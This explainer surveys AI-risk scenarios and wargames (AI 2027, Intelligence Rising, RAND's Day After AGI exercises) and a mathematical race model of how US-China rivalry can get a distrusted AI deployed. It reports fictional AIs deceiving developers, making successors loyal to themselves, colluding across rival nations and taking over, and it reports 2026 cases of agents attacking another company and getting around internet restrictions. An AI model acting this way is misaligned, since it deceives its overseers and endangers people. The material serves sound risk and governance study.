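# Scenarios and wargames in which a misaligned AI exploits great-power rivalry

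## What these exercises are and how they reach an ending

Since about 2018, researchers at universities, think tanks and small non-profit groups have written scenarios and run games in which an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system with goals of its own gains power because the people who might stop it are competing with one another. The competitors are usually the United States and China, sometimes rival companies, and often both. Some exercises are long public texts, while others are tabletop games with former officials among the players. All of them are structured conjecture, and whether the players in a game make peace shows only how that group responded to that story on that day.

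A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system may be too weak to do any harm. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A company may keep a misaligned system securely contained, and people may lose control of a system whose goals nobody knows. *Leverage* is the ability to get concessions, resources or freedom of action because others need you or fear losing you to a rival. An AI system can have leverage without threatening anyone if a government believes that switching it off would give a rival the lead. Many of the exercises also refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) defines as extremely capable AI that equals humans across most, if not all, domains.

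### The central idea

A developer with no competitors might believe, to use invented numbers, that its new system has a one in ten chance of escaping control and that another year of testing would cut this to one in a hundred. The delay would mean some lost profit and some impatience, but most people would wait.

If a rival is six months behind, waiting a year means losing the lead, perhaps for good. Waiting also improves safety less than it would without a rival, because the rival will have released its own system in the meantime, with its own one-in-ten risk, and an AI system that escapes in one country may spread to others. The rival reasons the same way. Each therefore accepts a risk from its own AI that it would refuse if it were alone, and each can say, with some justification, that the other left it little choice.

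RAND, the American non-profit research organisation behind many of the exercises described here, has built a model of this race. The dangers it covers include an uncontrolled AGI, misuse by non-experts and a war between great powers. In the model, the incentives keep favouring speed until the rivals have a way to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the risks and knows that the other does too. RAND concedes that the model leaves out much of the present race's complexity.

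The exercises add the AI itself as a third party to the rivalry. A developer in a hurry gives its system more work and more access, and checks the results less carefully. A government that fears its rival hesitates to shut the system down when something looks wrong. A misaligned system that can plan benefits from all of this, and may find ways to prolong the fear. The claims about developers and governments need only ordinary assumptions about competition, but the AI's role depends on it having lasting goals, understanding the politics around it and acting on that understanding. The exercises have to invent this part because there is no record of such a system to consult yet.

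### Where the method comes from

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces such games to the wargames of late eighteenth-century Prussia. During the Cold War, RAND and the American military adapted the form to crises with the Soviet Union, with players acting as statesmen as well as generals. RAND later used a shorter format, called "The Day After . . .", to study nuclear proliferation. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, its researchers then used that format for an exercise on an imagined conflict with Iran, which they ran six times between January and June 1995 and revised as they went. RAND's current AI exercises take their name and method from that format.

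Following the scholar Edward Parson, Avin and colleagues argue that a role-play suits a problem whose key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, whose options are ambiguous or poorly known, and which may require many complex organisations to work together. They add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that large changes lie ahead and that the decision-makers are in conflict. A race between states to build AGI meets all five conditions almost by definition.

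Role-playing also has some experimental support. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting the decisions that parties to a conflict will make. People who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position forecast badly, even if they were experts, while groups who acted out the roles and dealt with one another came much closer to the actual decisions. The finding favours role-playing, but it applies only partly to games about a misaligned AI. The parties in those conflicts were human, and the researchers could compare each forecast with a known outcome, whereas these games have no outcome to compare with and include a kind of party that no player has met.

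### The written scenario

A *scenario* is a written account of one possible future. Its authors choose the events, including what the AI wants, how well it hides this and whether it succeeds. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit forecasting group in California.

OpenBrain, an invented American company, trains a series of AI agents to do AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. China has gathered its best researchers and chips around a company called DeepCent, and early in 2027 it steals the weights of Agent-2 (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it). Washington draws closer to OpenBrain. By the autumn Agent-4 outperforms every human researcher at the company, and the safety staff find strong but inconclusive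 evidence that it is misaligned and has been deceiving them. The story leaks to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep Agent-4 at work or restrict it, with DeepCent about two months behind. The plot forks at this decision. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 at work, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. That successor wins the government's trust, helps run an arms build-up, strikes a sham peace with China's equally misaligned AI and takes part in wiping out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who expose it. OpenBrain rebuilds from an older model whose reasoning people can read, and the United States reaches a settlement with China that leaves a small group of Americans in command of enormously powerful AI.

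Kokotajlo and colleagues describe writing the story one period at a time, without aiming at a particular ending, and arriving first at the race ending. They added the other branch to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises they had already run. Because the scenario and the group's games reflect the same thinking, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, in which several AI companies compete.

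### The game with teams, turns and rulings

A *tabletop exercise* is a discussion-based game in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding situation. A facilitator, a rule or a dice roll determines the results of players' moves, a process called *adjudication*.

Intelligence Rising, the longest-running AI game of this type, began with almost no rules. In the early version that Avin and colleagues describe, players chose their own roles and could try anything they had the time and imagination for. A game lasted four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Each turn, the players negotiated, then took private and public actions, and the facilitator updated them on the state of the world. To discourage both timid and silly play, the designers suggested that about one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thinks the real actor would have only a ten per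 cent chance of doing.

The facilitator decided the result of each action using a "world model", one person's picture of how AI and politics work, sometimes with help from a random number generator. The designers considered this a weakness and tried to reduce it by keeping up with the research literature and by holding a debrief, in which the facilitator revealed hidden information and the players could dispute the rulings. One game, with three people playing the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and press reports that someone had built AGI. Sources in those reports were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe, and the game ended before the players learned whether it was.

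The next version was more structured, with eight roles in four teams (the American and Chinese governments, and the companies Alphabet and Tencent), a fixed technology tree, and dice rolls to decide whether research succeeded. Four teams are still typical, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In the mature game, a dice roll called the safety check determines whether the most advanced AI is safe once a team deploys it. So no player in Intelligence Rising takes the role of the AI, and the facilitator tells the players what happens after the roll.

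In the AI Futures Project's own tabletop exercise, a human player rather than a die decides what the AI does. The player can lie, bargain, wait for a better moment and exploit a quarrel between two governments. The drawback is that the AI's cunning is that of one person, who also knows what sort of story everyone has come to play out.

RAND has two games about rivalry between states. Tsunami is about how the development and deployment of AGI affects relations between states, and how national leaders make decisions while their societies are absorbing the technology. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, which is about the conditions under which one competitor might take preventive action, using cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's progress.

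### The two-hour crisis discussion

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are much shorter, and the players have far less influence on events. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the procedure in detail. Ten to sixteen people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in an emergency, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The session takes two hours, and the players need no preparation. The story is set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like today's.

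Play has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the group on a crisis, and the group questions the expert and debates what to recommend. In the second, the crisis moves on, usually for the worse, and they debate again. In Robot Insurgency, the first briefing reports a vast cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The second, set a week later, attributes the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through the world's digital systems for no known reason. RAND wrote this development in advance, so the players cannot prevent it through their choices in the first turn. No one plays the AI, and its actions are set by the briefings.

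The exercise then stops. The facilitator asks the players to look back on their first responses, and in some sessions to consider what could have prevented the crisis. Nobody rules on whether their final recommendations would have worked, so in that sense the format has no ending. The exercise produces notes, which analysts compare across sessions to identify the questions most central to the discussion and the capabilities and plans that players wished they had. Repeating the exercise with new people improves the evidence about how such people react, but it doesn't make the briefing any less speculative. The results also depend on who takes part. By Smith and colleagues' participant counts, current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions and analysts filled the other 33, and the mix varied a great deal between sessions.

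Two other stories in the series deal directly with rivalry. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise Two Moonshots in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend 200 billion dollars on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says that it has reached AGI itself and asks the government for support. The AI is something to compete for, and the briefings give it no actions of its own. Its role in Cyber Surprise is more ambiguous. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, that story opens with the discovery of a Chinese AI system that is rapidly repairing the weaknesses that American agencies had been using to read Chinese networks. Cyberattacks on the United States and Taiwan follow, and the players must consider whether China, an AI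 beyond its operators' control or some third party is behind them.

### The main exercises

| Exercise | Organisation | Date | Format | Number of runs | Who or what plays the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Written scenario with two endings | None (a text) | The authors |
| Scenario with several companies | AI Futures Project | 2026 | Written scenario | None (a text) | The authors |
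| Tabletop exercise | AI Futures Project | First runs before April 2025 | Game with roles and a facilitator | About 25 before *AI 2027* appeared | A human player |
| Intelligence Rising | Researchers at Cambridge, Auburn and Oxford (early version) | In development since about 2018 | Game with teams, turns and adjudication | More than 30 events by early 2020 | Facilitator and dice |
| Robot Insurgency | RAND | Played from spring 2025, published October 2025 | Two-hour crisis discussion | 4 | Scripted briefing |
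| Two Moonshots | RAND | Published October 2025 | Two-turn crisis discussion | 6 | Scripted briefing |
| Cyber Surprise | RAND | Played in 2025 | Crisis discussion | 6 | Scripted briefing |
| Tsunami | RAND | Published October 2025 | Game about relations between states | – | – |
| Breakwater | RAND | Published April 2026 | Game about preventive attack | – | – |

The dashes mark details that RAND leaves out of its summaries of Tsunami and Breakwater. The figures for the crisis discussions cover only the sessions behind each published report, and the full series is much larger. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Cyber Surprise is one of its five scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations.

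## How a race gets a distrusted AI deployed

People in these exercises often deploy an AI system they doubt is safe, because they fear losing the lead. Deployment here includes use inside a company as well as public release, since a system that does a company's research can do harm long before customers can use it.

### From a warning sign to continued use

The sequence begins with evidence of misalignment, which is rarely conclusive, and *AI 2027* gives a believable explanation of why. In the story, OpenBrain writes down the goals and rules its models should follow and trains each model on the document. Staff can check whether a model behaves properly in situations they have tried, but they cannot read its inner workings well enough to find out why it behaves that way. An early model, Agent-1, often tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few contrived demonstrations it hides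 evidence that it failed at a task. The staff wonder whether it is firmly committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. Both explanations fit what they have seen, so a manager who wants to carry on can choose the harmless one without being obviously unreasonable.

DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is about six months behind in mid-2026 but only two months behind by the time of the decision over Agent-4. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months investigating a suspect system and still be ahead, but a company with a two-month lead can't, even if the evidence against the system is the same. Decision-makers also have to guess how large their lead is, because rivals hide their progress and a theft can erase much of the lead overnight.

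Next, somebody estimates how many months of lead a pause would lose. The benefit of pausing is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows what an investigation would find or how far it would lower the chance of a disaster. Opponents of the pause then have an advantage in meetings because they can cite a number.

Withdrawing a distrusted AI would set a company back especially far in *AI 2027* because the systems under suspicion also do its research. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, which comes from better training methods rather than more computing power. The newest version of Agent-1 only doubles it. If the company withdrew Agent-2 and went back to Agent-1, this part of its research would slow by a third, and without any AI help it would slow by two thirds. Pausing later systems would slow research even more, and those systems could also do the most damage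 if they were misaligned.

So the system stays in use. Managers may add monitoring, or train the model not to repeat the worrying behaviour, which can remove the behaviour without fixing its cause. By the next warning, the company has built more of its work around the system, so a pause would be more disruptive. This can happen without anyone being reckless, but the people involved do have to believe that the lead matters a great deal and that the rival would neither stop if they stopped nor handle the technology any better. In Intelligence Rising, players have to make these judgements quickly, with incomplete information and a rival team across the room.

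### The rules of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the mature game. A session usually has 8 to 12 players, two or three to a team. The four teams are still the American and Chinese governments and one company from each country, although sometimes Microsoft replaces Alphabet or Baidu replaces Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In *Intelligence Rising*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge institute that helped create the game, describes the story as lasting about a decade, which makes roughly five turns.

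Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions. These can be anything the players can describe, such as a blockade, a new regulator or a recruitment drive. Because of the limit, a government busy with an election or a trade dispute may have no action left for AI safety. The team also divides its AI research capacity, a single score covering researchers, data and computing power, among projects. All teams commit to their moves before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once.

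A team can make either kind of move in secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. A government that sees no public work on advanced AI therefore can't rule out secret work. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, most teams used underhand methods in private while publicly presenting themselves as honest and criticising others' conduct.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances make others possible. The tree has two lanes, one for progress in language and in modelling the world, and one for progress in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in increasingly complex environments. Teams climb through four levels. The top level leads to *radically transformative AI* (RTAI), the most advanced AI in the game, comparable in its effect on society to farming or the steam engine. RTAI can be either AGI, which in this game means a single system that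 pursues goals on its own, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of more specialised systems.

Along the way, teams can develop applications, including automated discovery of software weaknesses and autonomous weapons. Many applications bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can reduce by using actions. The tree also contains safety technologies, but a company that works on these has less capacity left for climbing.

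Each team has a budget and separate scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power (the ability to attack and defend computer systems). Players build up these scores and spend them on policy actions, and the facilitator uses them to judge the results. Another score, out of ten, represents global stability. An American presidential election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator settles it with a dice roll that takes account of unemployment, unrest and foreign interference.

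Each team has its own victory conditions, and some outcomes make everyone lose. A state can win by accumulating enough of one of the three kinds of power. Occasionally a game ends before anyone reaches RTAI because one side has gained a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. More often, the game ends when a team deploys RTAI. The facilitator then rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe, and if it isn't, every team loses. Facilitators varied somewhat in how they decided how safe an advanced system was.

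These rules build part of the race into the game. Because a team can win alone but all the teams lose together, the rules reward taking risks that everyone shares. The designers also set up the game so that companies would move ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments acted early. When companies outrun their regulators in a session, the result partly reflects what the designers already believed. Players' behavior when they are about to deploy RTAI is more informative, because the rules leave that choice to them.

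### What happened in 43 games

Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher co-designed the game and ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours of play. They completed a written record for 17 of those games, or 40 per cent, and wrote reports to clients for about a quarter. For the study, each reread the records of his own games and listed what he had noticed. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, then led a session in which the three sorted their lists into common themes.

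The study therefore describes most results with phrases like "usually" or "in quite a few games", gives few exact counts, and relies on memory for many sessions. The players also came largely from groups already interested in AI and its risks. The study is good evidence of what three experienced facilitators came to expect, but weaker evidence of how often each event happened.

When all research was public, the technology companies almost always ended up in a race. They poached one another's researchers and favoured projects that would speed up later research. They also spent a good deal of negotiating time telling both governments that AI safety was important. Axios, in its report on the game, highlighted the contrast between this advice and the companies' neglect of safety internally. Near the end, companies put most of their capacity into reaching RTAI and turned to the missing safety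 technologies only when RTAI was almost within reach. Some companies tried to persuade governments to pay for the safety work, so that they wouldn't fall behind by paying for it alone.

Avin and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in almost all of the early games. Players put all the research resources they could spare into more advanced technology, even when the benefit was unclear and earlier advances had already proved risky or destabilising.

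Governments usually joined the race by funding companies, buying from them or partnering with them. In a large minority of games the states competed directly, which often required them to nationalise a company first. The American government found this harder than the Chinese government and more often settled for a partnership late in the game. In these partnerships, the company often made the final decision on deploying RTAI, while the state provided military protection. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones. An official who distrusted a system might therefore be unable to stop it, and might not even know how far the work had gone.

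Global stability typically fell from 7 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed side effects of AI and hostile acts between the United States and China. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to prevent it from reaching RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that a runner-up might feel justified in attacking because a rival's deployment of RTAI can look like a threat to other states' survival unless a treaty already protects their independence. Players in the role of the Chinese government also sometimes responded with force when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety.

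In the facilitators' experience, war never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, killed researchers or made them unavailable, and interrupted safety work. It also gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy AI quickly in the confusion. Fear of an attack can have a similar effect before any fighting starts, because a leader who expects one has less reason to spend another year on testing.

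Often more than one team reached RTAI on the same final turn, for instance because a breakthrough had become public or one team had stolen another's work. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everybody.

A world with three winners needs much better engineering from each of them than a world with one if the chance that every system is safe is to stay the same. Suppose that each system is safe with probability 0.7, a figure chosen only for illustration. Two systems are then both safe with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34. To raise the combined probability to 0.7, each of two systems would have to be safe with probability 0.84, and each of three with probability 0.89.

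Multiplying the numbers assumes that the systems fail independently, but real systems might share training methods and therefore flaws. The chance that two systems were both safe would stay at 0.7 if they always succeeded or failed together, and would fall to 0.4 if their failures never coincided. The game also doesn't allow a safe system to contain an unsafe one. If that were possible, several deployments could be less dangerous than the dice rolls imply.

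In almost all the games, the facilitator asked the deploying team whether it wanted to wait. No team chose to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Many players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and some had spent the previous hours making them in character.

This result may not show what real decision-makers would do. A player on the final turn has no later turn to wait for, and a wrong decision has no consequences outside the room. Players may also want to see how the dice fall. A real chief executive would have far more to lose, including his or her life. On the other hand, the players had no shareholders or investors and had not spent years building the system, and most of them had thought more about the danger than an average executive or minister has. It is hard to say which differences matter more.

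Players were more willing to stop before anyone had reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, when no team had to give up a victory that was already close. In some games they paused development at that stage and used the time to verify that the technology was safe. These pauses frequently led to better outcomes, although the facilitators thought the pauses were perhaps less realistic. Even when the powers agreed to go slowly and kept the agreement, the facilitator typically still rolled a die at the end, because the technical safety problem might remain unsolved.

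### The race as a mathematical model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several years before work on the game began. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

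A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is close to zero, skill hardly matters and teams compete by dropping their precautions.

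Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The derivation is easiest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*. Against this, the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

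*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. Each extra team, and each increase in enmity, lowers the level of precautions that a rational team will take.

In two other cases, the teams have more information. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it took more precautions, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake.

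The chances of disaster below follow from the formulas when *μ* is 2.

| Number of teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger throughout the table, but it can lower the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

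Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge in their model. A team that can't tell whether it is weak, or whether a rival is close, has less reason to gamble. But full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent in the first case and 56 per cent in the second. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy, which the result might seem to favour, can also prevent rivals from building trust and reaching agreements. Less enmity makes every version of the race safer, and they recommend sharing technology and merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams.

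The model leaves out much of what happens in the games. Only the first AI matters, so a second team's AI can't add another chance of disaster. Teams choose their precautions before they build anything, so nobody has to decide whether to continue after a warning sign appears. The AI has no goals and makes no moves. Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements, including uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams, and a race that develops step by step.

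The assumption that safety always slows development is also questionable. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that developers may need to make an AI safe in at least some respects before it is useful in the real world. If so, a team that dropped all its precautions would fall behind, so competing teams would keep some of them. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

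### The committee's vote in *AI 2027*

The dilemma in *AI 2027* is whether the oversight committee should vote to keep using Agent-4, which has been working on its successor, Agent-5. According to a summary by the forum user stanislavkrym, the charge is that OpenBrain's staff caught Agent-4 trying to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. The evidence is still open to dispute.

Committee members who want to continue can argue that nobody has proved Agent-4 is misaligned and that DeepCent will not wait while the Americans investigate. A pause might only replace a suspect American AI with a suspect Chinese one, built more hastily by people the committee can't influence. Agent-4 is also the best researcher available to the company for every task, including AI safety, so restricting it would slow the search for a solution.

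Members who want to restrict Agent-4 can reply that a lead is only worth having if OpenBrain controls the system that provides it. If Agent-4 is misaligned, keeping it at work gives Agent-4 the lead. Restricting a harmless system is also easier to correct than keeping a hostile one. The first mistake loses some weeks, but after the second, the next system will be loyal to Agent-4 and harder for people to understand, and the committee may have no real choice at any later meeting. Waiting for better evidence carries the same risk, because Agent-4 has every opportunity to hide that evidence.

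A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that Agent-4 as it stands leads to a safe outcome with probability 0.7 and that an investigation would raise this to 0.95. Suppose also that DeepCent takes the lead during the pause for the investigation with probability *r*, and that its AI is safe with probability 0.7. If the committee values a safe Chinese success at 1 − *e*, as in the race model, continuing is worth 0.7 and pausing is worth 0.95(1 − *r*) + 0.7*r*(1 − *e*).

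With enmity at 0.5, the committee should pause if the chance of losing the lead is below about 42 per cent. With enmity at 1, the limit falls to about 26 per cent. If the committee doesn't mind who wins, pausing is better unless losing the lead is certain. Two committees that agree completely about Agent-4 could therefore vote differently because one is more hostile to China.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as serious about AI safety as the American one, which weakens the argument that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous. The players were mostly Europeans and Americans, so this is better evidence of how they imagine China than of how seriously its government takes safety.

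In the race ending, the committee in effect clears Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it first takes a smaller step, cutting off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 have been using to coordinate. New evidence then appears, and the staff question Agent-4 and establish its guilt. OpenBrain later shuts it down, as described in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The main argument against restricting Agent-4 had been the lack of proof, which the committee obtained as a result of the restriction.

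China keeps racing in both endings, even when OpenBrain slows down, which stanislavkrym explains by saying that China can't slow down without falling further behind. OpenBrain merges with its former American rivals, which also reduces the number of competitors, as the race model recommends. But the slowdown succeeds largely because there is still enough of a lead to use up, and the writers chose the size of that lead. In the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, so it could lose first place during even a short investigation.

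### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI faced related real-world decisions in 2026. In July, it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. It later paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause its most capable models' other training, evaluation and tool use (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

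OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

These decisions contradict any strict version of the pattern in which no competitor ever stops. The September pause also went beyond holding back a release, because it affected work inside the company, where the committee in *AI 2027* has to make its choice. But OpenAI had clearer evidence than that committee does. Its agents had visibly broken out of their limits and had harmed another company in July, whereas the dispute over Agent-4 is about hidden intentions. A two-week pause also uses up little of a lead that a company measures in months. The September pause is a harder test, since OpenAI set no end date and made resuming depend on additional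 safeguards.

Anthropic's written policy is closer to the pattern. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its AI development to safety measures, and withdrew an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). In the race model, a leader who knows how close the others are follows almost the same rule. In an emergency, though, the company may act more or less cautiously than its policy commits it to.

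Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September, executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own, and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. A company that would accept a limit on all competitors, but would fall behind if it limited only itself, would have good reason to ask for this. The company players in Intelligence Rising also urged governments to take safety seriously, but then deployed their systems whenever they could, whereas OpenAI has at least stopped some of its work.

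## How theft and sabotage between rivals help the AI

A lead gives a company time to investigate a suspect system, but only if rivals can't steal its technology or destroy its computers. Rivals in these exercises often try, and a misaligned AI could gain from this even though none of them intends to help it. Once another country has stolen a flawed model, a government can't shut down every copy. Precautions against spies reduce the number of people who could notice that something is wrong. A developer that expects sabotage also has a reason to start using its system before the attack.

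The wargames show how readily people in these roles turn to theft and sabotage, because the players choose these methods themselves. The claim that this helps the AI rests almost entirely on the written scenarios.

### The theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts 2026 with the security of an ordinary, fast-growing technology company of about 3,000 employees. It is working on defences against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but is far from being able to stop a determined state. A year earlier, the most damaging thing a spy could have stolen was research ideas. The company's AI, Agent-1, now does some of its research, so China could speed up its own research by nearly 50 per cent by stealing the model's weights.

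China's leaders think they can probably steal a model only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They decide to wait for a better model than Agent-1, at the risk that security will tighten before they can steal it. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety staff find that Agent-2, if it ever escaped and wanted to survive, might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The company keeps the model secret. The only people who know its full abilities are the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years.

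In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government, whose officials are most interested in its use for cyberwarfare. The President decides against nationalising the company and instead adds security requirements to its defence contract, but these come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, but China still gets the weights. Russia also tries to steal them and fails.

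The United States responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team and launching cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant that is cut off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan, which brings them closer to war.

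China's gain doesn't last either. By August DeepCent is running the stolen model and training it further, but its AIs speed up research only tenfold, while OpenBrain's speed it up 25-fold. China expects to fall further behind and has lost its last spy at OpenBrain. Some of its leaders propose another theft, perhaps by sending people into a data centre, and others want to act against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made.

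In "AI 2027", the Agent-2 model that China steals is mostly aligned, so the theft does not put a hostile AI in both countries. Agent-2 flatters people and repeats the company's official line, but it has no plan against anybody. Agent-4 is the first model to work deliberately against its developers, and China never gets a copy of it. DeepCent's later systems go wrong during China's own hurried development. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought a second theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, was very plausible, and leaving it out was a close decision. If China had stolen Agent-4, copies of one system with the same goals would have been working in both countries, and neither government could have removed it alone.

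Agent-2 is nearly harmless itself, but its theft in February helps Agent-4 less directly, because it is one reason OpenBrain's lead shrinks from six months to two. The story doesn't separate the effect of the theft from that of China merging its AI research or stealing OpenBrain's ideas, but a model as useful as Agent-2 must account for a good part of the change. In October, in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, mainly because DeepCent is so close. If OpenBrain's lead had been two or three months longer, two members might have changed their votes and reversed the result.

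The AI Futures Project reused this theft in its 2026 scenario, in which China has spies in every leading American AGI company and steals Agent-2. The repetition shows that the group still finds such a theft believable, but it adds little evidence that one would happen or have these effects.

### What secrecy does to oversight

After the theft, the American government's first priority is to prevent another. By May 2027, everyone working on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreign employees, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety, the last group because it fears they will talk to outsiders. Losing them barely slows the work, since AI systems now do so much of it. Critics who are good at their jobs normally have some protection because the company needs their work, but automation removes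 that protection at the time when critics matter most.

Britain is also excluded. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the British government's AI institute before deployment, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment, so it can use Agent-3 internally for months without showing it to the institute. The measures don't fully work, because one remaining spy, who is not a Chinese national, keeps passing research secrets to Beijing until the US government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees in August. For about three months, China's intelligence service knows more about the most advanced American AI than America's allies do.

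OpenBrain's remaining safety researchers notice the misalignment despite the secrecy, and in October somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The scenario therefore only weakly supports the idea that secrecy lets a misaligned AI go unnoticed. Secrecy mainly affects the response, because outside experts have had no chance to study the system and the committee has to rely on a small group of insiders, some of whom want to carry on.

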